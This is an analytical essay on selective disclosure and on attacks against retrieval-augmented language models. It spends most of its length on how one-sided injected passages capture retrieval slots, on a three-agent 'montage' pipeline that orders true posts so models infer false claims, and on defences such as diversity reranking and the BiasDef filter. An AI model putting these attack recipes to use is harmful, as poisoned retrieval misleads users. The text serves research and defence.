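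Some curators can't choose which individual items to show. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2022) studied a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can leave out the earliest weeks, but can't remove a bad week from the middle. Suppose the weekly returns were low, low, high, low, high, high, high. The last three weeks contain three more high returns than low ones, and so do the last five. Jiang proved that the manager shows at least the last five weeks, including the bad one, because a fund with only three or four weeks of history couldn't match them. Sometimes the manager shows even more bad weeks. Unfavourable evidence in a curated record therefore doesn't prove that the curator has shown everything.

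### One item from a known pool

Knowing the size of the pool doesn't fully protect the reader if the curator can show only a few items from it. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses the extreme case, in which a sender has many true items and shows exactly one. Each item equals the truth plus a random error. The sender and the reader both want the reader's action to follow the truth, but the sender wants it shifted by a fixed amount. The reader knows the size of this shift and how many items the sender has.

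If the sender's choices tend to be 3 points too high, the reader will subtract 3. The sender then has a reason to pick an even higher item, and the reader a reason to subtract more. This escalation stops only when the sender is aiming so far from the truth that suitable items become scarce. If the sender aims at a point r above the truth but the nearest item is on average only δ above it, the equilibrium condition is

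r − δ = the sender's preferred action − the reader's preferred action

A sender with many items can nearly always find one at the point it aims for when that point is close to the truth, so r and δ are almost equal there. To create even a small gap between them, the sender has to aim far from the truth, where items are rare. A sender with many items and only slightly different preferences therefore shows something close to its most extreme item, even though it almost certainly has one that would have revealed the truth.

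The reader corrects for the slant and is right on average, but loses precision because extreme items are a poor guide to the truth. The size of the loss depends on how the errors are distributed. Haghtalab and colleagues analyzed a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than a bell curve. When its scale is 1, a single item picked at random has a variance of 2 around the truth. The better of two items, chosen by a sender who knows the truth and shares the reader's goals, has a variance of 0.5. The most extreme of a huge number of items still has a variance of about 1.64 after the reader's correction. The reader therefore learns more from a like-minded sender with two items than from an expert with thousands and a strong enough agenda. With bell-curve errors, the most extreme item varies less as the number of items grows, so an expert with enough items is the better source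 whatever the agenda.

Commitment helps the reader here, whereas in the prosecutor example it helped only the prosecutor, not the judge. This is because the sender here also loses when the reader is wrong about the truth. If the sender could promise a selection rule in advance, it would choose the one that gives the reader the most precise information. With enough items and common kinds of error, that rule is to show the item closest to the sender's own best estimate. A seller who only wants a sale doesn't lose when the reader is wrong. Haghtalab and colleagues cite Milgrom's result that such a seller, limited to a fixed number of data points, always shows the most favourable ones.

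### How people read what they can't see

All these readers reason correctly about what is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their laboratory game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver responded to the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

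That is enough to stop unraveling. If employers in the grades example assumed that a student who sent no transcript was an ordinary student with a 3.0, everyone below 3.0 would stay silent. The silent students would actually average 2.5, but none of them would have a reason to show their grades.

Receivers in a game like this have to guess the sender's strategy. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed that difficulty by having a computer choose the evidence by a rule participants knew. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding numbers from the other side only if it needed them to reach three. Participants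 had to pass a test on these rules before starting.

Anyone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that each hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, an average of 70. In one task, participants whose first number was 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130, and counting the two hidden ones as 70 each brings the estimate down to 110. The 38 participants in a control group got the same information but saw the hidden numbers on screen as 70s, and they answered 109.8 on average. The 74 participants who had to infer the hidden numbers answered 119.4 on average.

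Enke measured this selection neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct calculation and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. The mean across the eight tasks was about 0.5, but 87% of participants who followed a stable rule made either the full correction or none. The neglect also cost participants money, with expected earnings from the tasks of €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

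Almost 80% of participants could correctly state the average of numbers drawn only from above or below 100, so arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Enke's other experiments suggest that many people never thought about the hidden numbers. When the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, leaving no slant to correct, participants ignored them just as often. When Enke replaced awkward visible numbers such as 104 and 148 with repeated 130s, neglect fell by 0.2 to 0.3, although the hidden numbers were equally hard to infer in both versions. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut mean neglect from 0.5 to 0.3 and median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1.

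The two studies differ on feedback. Jin and colleagues found that people lacked scepticism when they got no repeated feedback, while Enke's participants did no better after three rounds in which they learned the right answers. Three rounds may be too few. It may also be easier to learn that a particular kind of sender hides bad news than to learn a statistical correction from noisy results. Enke's computer also returned what agreed with the participant's first guess, rather than selecting evidence to persuade them. A research agent can filter its own evidence in the same way if its early reading shapes its later searches.

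### What a sceptical system would have to know

The chance that a missing document exists is one of the most important of these quantities and the hardest to find. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, suppose the system reading the documents assumes that curators hold evidence half the time when they hold it 99% of the time. It will rate a silence at 0.41 when the true average is 0.21. If it assumes 99% when the truth is half, it will rate a silence at 0.09 when the true average is 0.46, and most of the curators it marks down will have had nothing to show. A general instruction to be suspicious of missing evidence can't fix both errors.

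Outside sources can sometimes show how many documents exist. A registry of clinical trials lists the studies researchers began, and a company that publishes accounts every year must have accounts for a year missing from the folder. For other documents, such as internal memos or customer complaints, the system would need an estimate of how many an organisation of that size normally has.

The system would also need the number of candidate documents. A search tool could report this with little extra work, since it already has counts of the passages that matched the query and those that a filter or reranker removed. The useful figure is the number of independent sources, since restatements add no evidence. A party who supplies the whole folder could state how many documents it chose from, but the system would need a way to check that number.

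The correction also depends on who selected the documents, what they wanted and what they could remove. If a seller assembled the record, it needs correcting in one direction, but the same documents from a neutral archive may need no correction. If the curator could only cut off the start of a series, the middle is reliable, but if they could drop any item, a natural-looking mix of good and bad results proves little. If space was short, some of the omissions have an innocent explanation.

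These facts would help only if the system used them. Enke's participants knew the selection rule and could do the calculations, but many still averaged the evidence they saw. The hint worked fairly well on people, but a similar line in a prompt would have to be tested on language models to see if it helps them too.

Missing evidence is harder to interpret in an open collection because no one person is responsible for what is missing. If a RAG system finds no study against a drug, there may be no such study, the collection may never have included it, or the retriever may have ranked it sixth when the model had room for five. Each possibility works like the chance in Dye's model that the curator has no evidence. It makes it reasonable to read less into the gap, which helps a curator who did remove the study.

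## One-sided true passages added to a shared collection

In their study of Epistemic Bias Injection, Wu and Saxena measured how well a curator can displace opposing documents by adding one-sided passages to a shared collection. On 452 disputed questions, five added passages filled about 93% of the places in the record and moved the answers well towards the side they favoured. The study is much weaker evidence that true passages can do this, because a language model wrote the added passages and Wu and Saxena checked their accuracy only crudely.

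In one of their examples, a user asks whether cryptocurrency is a safe investment in 2025. The attacker's passage reports that early investors in Ethereum saw returns of over 400% in 2021, and the model answers that cryptocurrency has been one of the most lucrative investments of recent years. The passage could be entirely accurate, but it leaves out the market's collapse in 2022.

### A number for which way a passage leans

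To measure an effect like this on hundreds of questions, researchers need a way to score a text's slant without having people label each text. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a score to audit search engines, and Wu and Saxena adapted it.

For each question, a language model first writes eight passages that take different views, and an encoder turns them into arrows. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the eight arrows differ most, known as the first principal component. The polarization score (PS) of any passage d is its position along that direction:

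PS(d) = (E(d) − m) · u

Here E(d) is the passage's embedding, m is the average of the eight embeddings, and u is the unit vector along the first principal component.

In a toy two-dimensional space, two passages supporting a policy sit at (5, 3) and (7, 3), and two opposing it sit at (5, −3) and (7, −3). Their average is (6, 0). The passages differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 6 in the second, so the first principal component is the vertical direction. The supporting passages score 3 and the opposing ones −3. A new passage at (6, 2) scores 2, which puts it near the supporting side, and one at (9, 0) scores 0. Which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary, so "positive" and "negative" in the results below only name the two ends of a debate.

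How well the score separates the two sides depends on the encoder. Ziems and colleagues tested 124 encoders on machine-written documents, with four documents on each side of a question. The worst encoder put 73% of documents on the correct side, the average was about 86%, and the best, sentence-t5-xl, which Wu and Saxena's attacker used, reached 95%. Because the score's sign is arbitrary, Ziems and colleagues labeled the sides whichever way gave the better result, so even random labels would have scored above 60%. Real web pages are usually less polarized than the test documents, and the test didn't measure how far each document leaned. The largest difference between eight passages also may not be the one between support and opposition. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that a debate can have several dimensions and that their score captures one.

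### How the attack works

Wu and Saxena's attacker generates the eight passages, scores them, and keeps the two at the extremes. A language model then writes ten new articles imitating each one, with the same stance and intensity but different wording. The attacker adds one, five or ten articles from one side to the collection. The attacker doesn't know which encoder the target system uses, and in the tests the two used different encoders.

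An ideal passage for this purpose meets two conditions. It matches the question more closely than any ordinary passage, so the retriever ranks it first, and its polarization score is further toward the chosen side than that of any ordinary passage. About three quarters of the generated articles met both conditions.

The questions, such as whether Karl Marx should be considered a revolutionary thinker, came from a dataset that Ziems and colleagues built from controversial Wikipedia topics. The collection held 4,662 pages, or about ten per question. Wu and Saxena describe them as Wikipedia pages, but Ziems and colleagues say they collected them from the top ten Google results for each question. The system gave the five best matches to the model that wrote the answer.

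When the attacker added a single article, it nearly always took one of the five places. Five articles took 92% to 93% of the places, depending on the side, and ten took 97% to 98%. Relevant ordinary pages held 64% of the places before the attack and only 6% or 7% after the attacker added five articles.

The ordinary pages were typically long, many over 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and covered many other topics, while the attacker's articles answered exactly this question. A curator who could add only genuine reports by other people would probably need more of them to fill the same five places.

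### How far the answers moved

The main model tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Without an attack, its answers were on average 0.060 from the zero point, in either direction. Adding five articles moved its answers by 125% of that distance in the negative direction or 203% in the positive direction. An answer that started at zero would therefore end, on average, at about −0.075 or 0.12, farther from zero than the model's answers usually are without an attack.

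A single article, which took one of the five retrieved places, moved the answer about 1.6 times as far as it moved the average score of the five passages (0.040 or 0.055, compared with 0.025 or 0.033). The model may have relied more on an article that addressed the question directly than on long pages that only touched on it. When five articles filled nearly the whole record, the answers moved less than the passages' average score did.

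The percentages can mislead when normal answers are close to zero. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that Wu and Saxena had a model rewrite as open-ended ones, five articles moved the answers by about 0.06, less than the 0.075 to 0.12 on the disputed questions. As a percentage, the movement was far larger than on the disputed questions, at 438% to 454%, because normal answers averaged only 0.013 from zero, with a margin of error of 85%. On a collection of Reddit discussions, the movement was under 0.01. The attacker was adding to a much larger pool there, and even ten articles amounted to only a fifth of the ordinary passages per question.

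The score also measures direction, not error. Its zero point is the average of eight machine-written essays, which has no particular connection to the truth. In the drug example, the right answer was 16%, so a reader who moved there from 50% would have moved away from the middle and towards the truth. Many of the disputed questions have no agreed answer. The experiment shows that the attacker influenced the answers, but it can't show how often this made them wrong. The average shift also doesn't show how many answers changed sides.

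Wu and Saxena also leave to future work the question of how much the shifted answers would affect people. In related work on search results, Ziems and colleagues built a measure of slanted ranking from their polarization scores and found that it helped predict how a list of results would shift a reader's opinion, provided the reader clicked on at least one. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes a more direct test of how a related attack affects opinions. Half of its 54 participants used a question-answering system before the researchers manipulated its documents and half used it afterwards, and all then rated their opinions on three controversial topics from 1 to 7. A similar experiment with Wu and Saxena's articles would show whether readers would notice a shift of 0.12.

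### Three models with the same documents

Wu and Saxena gave the same retrieved passages to three old models of very different sizes. The table shows how far the answers moved towards the negative and positive ends, as a percentage of each model's normal distance from zero, which ranged only from 0.060 to 0.068.

| Model | One article added | Five added | Ten added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% / 100% | 132% / 179% | 140% / 178% |
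| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67% / 92% | 125% / 203% | 132% / 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% / 36% | 115% / 185% | 122% / 201% |

They conclude that models are similarly vulnerable regardless of size or design. That is true of the columns for five and ten articles, but in the first column, with one slanted article among five passages, GPT-4.1 moved roughly half as far as Llama-3-8B in one direction and about a third as far in the other. The larger model seems to have used the other passages to offset the article. When the attacker's articles filled the record, almost no opposing evidence was left, and GPT-4.1's advantage nearly disappeared. A stronger model can make better use of opposing evidence, but only if the retriever returns some.

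The models' judgments shifted even though the prompt told them to consider the arguments and evidence carefully and form their own conclusion. The prompt also told them not to simply summarize or list the passages, which may have discouraged answers that set out both sides. The shifts might therefore be smaller in a system that asks for a survey of views.

### Why fact-checking doesn't catch it

Wu and Saxena ran the attacker's articles and ordinary pages through WikiCheck, an automatic tool that compares a sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The tool couldn't judge 68% to 69% of the sentences in the attacker's articles or 71% of those in the ordinary pages. Of the sentences it could judge, it refuted 21% to 27% in the attacker's articles and 37% in the ordinary pages. A filter that discarded the passages with the most refuted sentences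 would tend to discard the ordinary pages first.

These figures show that the tool can't pick out the attacker's articles, not that the articles are true. Taken at face value, they mean that more than a fifth of the checkable sentences are false. Wu and Saxena suggest that many refutations are mistakes, since a sentence can be true in context and look false on its own, and note that the tool isn't fully reliable. But a tool that makes so many mistakes can't show that the other sentences are true either, and it gave no verdict on over two thirds of them. The instructions for writing the articles specified persuasion and a matching slant, not accuracy. Language models invent facts when writing to persuade, as the models that played prosecutors in the Old Bailey trials did.

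The experiment is therefore best read as a test of one-sided articles that pass an automatic fact-check. The effect on retrieval should also hold for true articles, because the similarity score does not depend on whether an article is true. The effect on answers is less certain, because a writer who must stick to facts may have fewer striking claims to offer, particularly when the evidence strongly favors the other side.

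Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that agents should fact-check what they read. The attacks he considers include biased documents, documents that omit details, and plain lies. In his proposed defence, the agent decides which claims are worth checking, searches for evidence about them, investigates the source, then decides what to believe, and finally explains that decision to the user.

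Schlichtkrull tested part of the idea on 19 models with 60 fictional scenarios, covering areas such as fake charities, financial fraud and useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include a dubious document in a summary for a user. Without help, the models included about 88% of the documents on average. When he gave them a sentence refuting the document, the average fell to 39%. A critical description of the source alone lowered it to 15%, and both together lowered it to about 5%. GPT-4.1, which Wu and Saxena also tested, went from 90% to 45% with the refutation, 25% with the source description and 7% with both.

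The results are encouraging for false documents, but Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations in advance, and an accurate passage can't be refuted. Checking the statement about Ethereum's returns in 2021 would confirm it, and the agent might then trust the passage more. Schlichtkrull reports that even for ordinary claims, the best systems reach the right verdict only 60% to 65% of the time.

His other steps could help more against one-sided truth. Investigating the source could expose an attacker who writes the articles, though not a curator who adds genuine work by respectable authors. Searching for evidence could also help if the agent looked for what else is known about the question instead of checking whether each sentence is correct. A search on Ethereum's price since 2021 would turn up the crash. But the agent would have to search outside the shared collection, because searching it again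 would probably return more of the attacker's articles.

### Choosing passages that differ from each other

The attacker's articles resemble each other, since they all imitate the same original. A system can use this against them by refusing to fill the record with near-duplicates. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, picks passages one at a time. It starts with the closest match to the question and then repeatedly takes the passage with the highest value of

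λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

Wu and Saxena set λ to 0.5, a common choice. Suppose the first pick is one of the attacker's articles, and a second article from the same batch has a similarity of 0.95 to the question and 0.90 to the first pick. The second article scores 0.025. An ordinary page on the question, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.40, scores 0.15. A barely relevant page, with similarities of 0.50 and 0.10, scores highest at 0.20. A passage scores higher when it differs from the first pick, whether it takes the other side or is about something else.

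A newer method, SMART, also uses a language-inference model to estimate which passages contradict each other. It combines these estimates with the similarity scores to look for a set of passages that are relevant, varied and not in conflict. Neither method reserves places for each side of a question. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) explores this kind of remedy as evidence balancing.

The table gives the results when the attacker added five articles. In cells with two figures, the first is for the negative direction and the second for the positive. The last column compares the movement with each method's normal distance from zero, which was slightly smaller for MMR and SMART.

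| Method | Places taken by the attacker | Relevant pages, no attack | Relevant pages, under attack | Movement of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest matches | 93% / 92% | 64% | 6% / 7% | 125% / 203% |
| MMR | 22% / 23% | 34% | 26% / 27% | 87% / 118% |
| SMART | 21% / 21% | 35% | 26% / 26% | 80% / 105% |

Both methods reduced the attacker's articles from nearly five places to about one, and reduced the movement of the answers by roughly 40% to 50% in absolute terms. But they also nearly halved the share of relevant pages when there was no attack. Under attack, about half of the record was neither the attacker's work nor relevant to the question. The attacker's one remaining article therefore had little competition, which may explain why the answers still moved so far.

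Diversity reranking didn't help when only one article was added. The article duplicated nothing, so it kept its place nearly every time. Under MMR, the answers moved by about 0.048 and 0.067, slightly further than the 0.040 and 0.055 with no defence. A patient attacker could also vary the articles more, and Wu and Saxena point out that these methods can't fully keep out passages that are diverse in form.

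They tested a third method, BRRA, but its published figures are inconsistent. BRRA adds random noise to the question's vector, searches with several noisy versions, and favours the passages that come up most often. According to the retrieval figures, the attacker's passages took only 19% of the places under BRRA after five additions and 20% after ten. Yet the retrieved passages and the answers shifted about as far as they did with no defence, and relevant pages fell to 5% and then 1% of the record. One slanted passage in five could hardly have caused changes that large.

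The most likely explanation is an arithmetic error. BRRA's figures for one, five and ten additions become 20%, 95% and 100% when multiplied by five, almost the same as with no defence. Those figures would match everything else reported about the method, as well as Wu and Saxena's explanation of why it is weak. They say that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the noise barely changes the arrow's direction, so the noisy searches return nearly the same passages. Until someone checks the data, BRRA's low figures shouldn't count as evidence that it blocks the attacker.

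### Filtering by relevance and slant together

Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, relies on the two conditions that make an added passage effective. If the attacker's passages are both the closest matches and the most slanted, the top-ranked passages will be slanted in a way that the rest aren't.

The filter takes the 20 passages closest to the question and calculates polarization scores from those passages alone, since the defender doesn't have the attacker's eight essays. It then tries every possible cut-off in similarity. Each cut-off divides the passages into an upper and a lower group, and the filter compares how the scores are spread in the two. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With the scores sorted into bands, it is

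KL = sum over bands of P × log(P / Q)

where P is the share of the upper group that falls in a band and Q is the share of the lower group. The sum is large when the upper group is concentrated in bands where the lower group has few passages.

Suppose the attacker's five articles rank first and all fall in one extreme band, while 15 ordinary passages are spread evenly over three other bands. An empty band is counted as a share of 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. The divergence is highest, at 6.9, when the cut-off is directly below the five articles. If the cut-off is one passage too low, the upper group includes an ordinary passage and the divergence falls to about 5.5. If it is one passage too high, the lower group includes one of the attacker's articles, so its extreme band is no longer empty and the divergence falls to 2.8.

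Wu and Saxena proved that if every added passage meets both conditions, the divergence has a local maximum at the cut-off that separates the two groups exactly. About a quarter of the generated articles failed at least one condition, so the working filter makes two corrections. It first restores passages from the upper group whose scores look like those of the lower group, then removes passages from the lower group whose embeddings lie close to the suspicious cluster.

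The filter did much better than diversity reranking. With five articles added, the attacker's articles held 15% of the places and relevant pages held 41% to 42%. The DeepSeek model's answers moved by 28% and 12% of their normal distance from zero, compared with 125% and 203% without a defence. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 12% and 19%. The filter kept every added article out of the record for about 73% of the questions and took just under half a second per question. The HotpotQA results are harder to trust because the normal distance from zero appears there as a negative number, which is impossible for an average of absolute values.

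The articles that got through were mostly those that broke one of the theorem's conditions. When the attacker added five, 19% to 20% of the articles that met both conditions evaded the filter, but 60% to 67% of the others did. Numbers mattered as well:

| Articles added | Evaded the filter, both conditions met | Evaded the filter, others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–29% | 86–93% |
| 5 | 19–20% | 60–67% |
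| 10 | 9–11% | 31–32% |

A large batch of similar articles changes the pattern of scores enough to be detected, while a single article hardly changes it. The attacker's true share of the record may be somewhat higher than the reported 15%. The articles that met both conditions and evaded the filter are enough to account for all of that 15%, so it doesn't include the less slanted articles that also got through, even though some of them outranked every ordinary page.

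An attacker who knows about the filter could therefore add a few moderately slanted passages instead of many extreme ones, though less slanted passages move the answer less. A curator working with genuine documents might end up with such a set anyway, because real reports vary in slant and seldom match a question perfectly. Wu and Saxena also consider an attacker who adds passages from both sides to make the model's answer vague. This mixture needn't favor either side, so a filter that looks for slant among the top-ranked passages might miss it. A vague answer might be enough for a company that wants to weaken a well-supported criticism of its product.

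The filter can also remove honest evidence. Wu and Saxena accept that no filter can always tell a planted passage from an ordinary one with a strong view. With no attack, BiasDef reduced the share of relevant pages from 64% to 55%. The risk is greatest when the most relevant documents agree because the facts are clear. If the studies that most directly test a drug all find that it doesn't work, while less direct discussions reach mixed conclusions, those studies will be both the closest matches and the furthest to one side, and the filter removes documents that fit this pattern.

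## True posts arranged to suggest a false story

A filter for slanted passages has little to detect when no single passage argues for the conclusion. One-sided injection relies on passages that each take a side. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, instead gave models feeds of short factual posts and left them to draw the false conclusion themselves. In one example, the posts said that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was outside the Charlie Hebdo offices in Paris when the 2015 attack began, that he was the first to confront the attackers, and that he died. A model that read them concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts had said. In fact, the attackers had already killed people inside the building.

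The 14 models in the study accepted such claims more than 70% of the time on average. Some of the posts came close to stating the claim, and nobody had shown most of the claims to be false, so this figure doesn't measure how often true posts produced false beliefs.

### Two conditions and three roles

The attack has to meet two conditions. Under "local truth", every fragment e must be certain given the real state of the world, G*:

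P(e | G*) = 1

Under "global lie", the fragments together, E, must make the reader believe a fabricated account more than the real one:

P(fabricated account | E) > P(real account | E)

The second condition describes the reader's belief but doesn't require a mistake. If the selected fragments favour the wrong account and the facts against it are elsewhere, a careful reader can meet the condition too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, changed the condition so that the evidence must fail to establish the claim and the reader must accept the claim anyway. This is closer to a definition of an error, though evidence that falls short of proof can still make a claim probable.

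The attack, called Generative Montage, divides the work among three copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The Writer picks posts about the event and drafts an account that makes the target claim plausible without asserting it. It may use vague wording but not invent facts. The Editor cuts the draft into short posts and arranges them so that suggestive details sit close together and clarifications come late. The Director checks each version against the original posts, rates how strongly it suggests the claim, and sends weak versions back with criticism. A typical feed has about seven posts, which appear under different simulated users' names so that one author's story looks like several independent reports.

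### Why order suggests a link

The name comes from film editing. In the Kuleshov effect, viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the shots around it. Text can work similarly. If a post about a factory restarting its furnaces comes just before one about neighbours with headaches, many readers will suspect the factory. Neither post mentions a cause, and the headaches may have started the day before the furnaces did.

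Language models have inferred causes from the order in which events are presented, even when the text contradicted the inference. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, had models read stories that stated outright which event caused which. GPT-4o did well when a story mentioned causes before effects, but worse when it mentioned effects first, because it often took the event mentioned first for the cause. Step-by-step reasoning didn't fix this. Having the model write out the whole chain of causes helped when the researchers took the answer directly from that chain, but the error returned when they showed the model the story again along with its chain. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found that Llama 2 models trained on statements about which event came first inferred that the earlier event caused the later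 one, and that larger models did so more.

Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to stories. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), the order of the text shifted the judgments of two 27-billion-parameter models by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. A sham control reduced these effects to 16.0 and 11.7 points, so they depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models rely more on the assertion immediately before the question. This should work against an Editor who leaves clarifications until the end. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that a document's rank in the search results made little difference for research agents that read false documents.

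Most of the claims Hu and colleagues use as illustrations concern facts such as who died first, how many hostages were in a café, when a plane disappeared from radar, and what religion a gunman had, rather than causes. In the café example, the feed mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model took 13 as the number of hostages. Across the examples, the reader fills in a missing connection, whether or not it is causal.

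### Rumours from six news events

The target claims come from PHEME, an older collection of Twitter conversations about news events, in which journalists labelled the rumours. Hu and colleagues built a dataset called CoPHEME from six of its events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings airliner, and a stretch of 2015 when Vladimir Putin made no public appearances. They took 4,950 pieces of evidence from conversations labelled "true" or "non-rumour" and 1,090 target claims from those labelled "false" or "unverified".

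Each model first read a feed without seeing the target claim and reported its main conclusion, its reasons and its confidence from 0 to 1. It then saw the target claim and judged it true or false. The researchers ran this five times per claim. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the model accepted the claim. A second measure counts only runs in which the model also reported a confidence of at least 0.8. But the model reported that confidence before seeing the target claim, so it doesn't show how sure the model was of the claim.

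Both papers report testing all 1,090 claims, but the published percentages fit a much smaller test. For the Putin event, most models' rates are multiples of one thirtieth. Six claims with five runs each would produce this pattern, but the dataset lists 126 claims for that event. The same reasoning gives 158 claims across all six events, which matches the number of rumours in the follow-up after duplicates are removed. The Germanwings results appear to rest on only 11 claims, and the Putin results on only six.

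### How often the models accepted the claims

On average, proprietary models accepted the target claims in 74.4% of runs and open-weight models in 70.6%. The follow-up corrects the open-weight figure to 70.3%. The table lists older or smaller models first within each family. For the last two families, the labels give parameter counts in billions.

| Family | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91.5% (3), 76.7% (3.5), 42.4% (4.5) |
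| GPT-4o | 83.1% (mini), 77.4% (full size) |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% (nano), 72.7% (mini), 65.9% (full size) |
| Qwen2.5 | 55.4% (3B), 67.1% (7B), 71.9% (14B) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 71.6% (1.5B), 79.2% (7B), 76.8% (14B) |

To find out which parts of the attack mattered, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time on the Charlie Hebdo claims:

| Version of the attack | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% |
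| Without the Editor's ordering | 69.7% |
| Without the Director's criticism | 63.5% |
| One model, one prompt | 26.8% |

The Editor's ordering therefore added 7.3 points, a modest part of the total. This doesn't measure the full effect of ordering, since the version without the Editor still followed the order of the Writer's draft. The large drop in the last row is harder to interpret because the single prompt removed the separate roles, all the rounds of revision and most of the computation at once.

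Longer feeds weren't always more persuasive. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo claims peaked at 11 to 15 posts and fell at 16 to 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that a short feed has too little material to build a story from, while a long one introduces contradictions. They didn't test this explanation, and the feeds differed in content as well as length.

### Whether better reasoning makes it worse

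*Lying with Truths* claims that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, based on evidence from small open-weight models. The DeepSeek models in the table are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. At 7 billion parameters, the DeepSeek version's acceptance rate for the claims was 12 percentage points higher than the ordinary Qwen model's, and at 14 billion it was about 5 points higher. But the two versions had different training, so reasoning isn't the only possible cause.

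Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance by 3.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 4.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The second figure seems to use the wrong baseline, 77.0%, which is the larger DeepSeek model's rate. The follow-up reports a gain of 6.8 points from a baseline of 74.9%. For both models, the comparison covers only the Charlie Hebdo claims. If that event had 35 test claims, as the percentages suggest, the gains are about 5 runs out of 175 for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek.

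The proprietary models showed the opposite trend. Within GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, larger models accepted fewer claims, and each new Claude Haiku accepted fewer than the last. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker safety training in open-weight models, but they didn't test that either. Alternatively, very small models may often fail to connect the posts at all, while somewhat better ones connect them too readily and stronger ones detect that the connection is missing. All 14 models are now old, and the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the most resistant. The follow-up's abstract no longer claims that reasoning increases susceptibility. The results do support the narrower claim that telling a small model to think step by step doesn't protect it.

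### What the models would have believed anyway

The original paper doesn't report how often the models accept the same claims without the attack. This matters because some of the rumours were well known, and a model that must answer true or false may often say "true". The follow-up partly fills the gap with three small models:

| Model | No feed | Attack feed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 57.2% |
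| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 89.0% |

The feeds changed the answers, but neither paper reports how often the models accept the claims after reading an equally long feed of ordinary posts about the event. That comparison would separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of reading any posts about the event.

The attack was much less successful when the researchers replaced the names in the evidence with fictional ones and generated new feeds. Even after they put the real names back into these feeds, the three models' acceptance rates for the claims were 23 to 24 percentage points lower than with the original feeds. Swapping the names in the original feeds made almost no difference. GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the feeds, could identify the event behind 44.5% of the claims with real names but only 5.5% with fictional ones, so it may have used its memory of the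 rumours when it wrote the original feeds.

The attacker's posts also made up the whole feed. The paper describes an attacker who posts in public, but this setup gives the attacker the control of a curator who supplies the entire record. On a real platform, the posts would appear among ordinary ones, including corrections. In one of the follow-up's experiments, the researchers identified, for each of six small models, the post in each attack feed that most raised belief in the claim when the model read it alone. Deleting that post reversed an accepting verdict in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random other post. But inserting it into a feed of ordinary reports had no consistent effect on belief. The post's influence depended on the posts around it, which supports the idea of montage but also suggests that an attacker would have to control much of what the model reads.

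### Were the posts true and the claims false?

The condition of local truth is strict, but the Director that enforced it was a copy of the model that wrote the posts, and some published examples look doubtful. One target claim was that journalists had been told not to leave Moscow because a major Kremlin announcement was pending. The Writer's draft mentioned journalists who had been asked to stay and an anticipated major statement, which is nearly the claim itself. If nobody had asked journalists to stay, the draft contained a falsehood. In the follow-up, an automatic classifier found that 6.3% of the rumour feeds included a post that, if true, would prove the target claim. If the classifier was right, any such post is false whenever the target claim is false.

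The source material was also less certain than it sounds. The label counts in *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) show that about 80% of CoPHEME's evidence is labelled "non-rumour". That label covers every post that isn't a rumour, whether or not anyone confirmed it.

The labels on the targets are a bigger problem. By the same counts, only 402 of the 1,090 target claims were false and the other 688 (63%) were unverified, but *Lying with Truths* treats them all as fabrications. For Ferguson, only eight of 274 were false. One of the paper's examples of a successful deception is a model accepting the claim that the suspect in the Ottawa shooting was a Canadian convert to Islam. The model was right, because the gunman, Michael Zehaf-Bibeau, was one.

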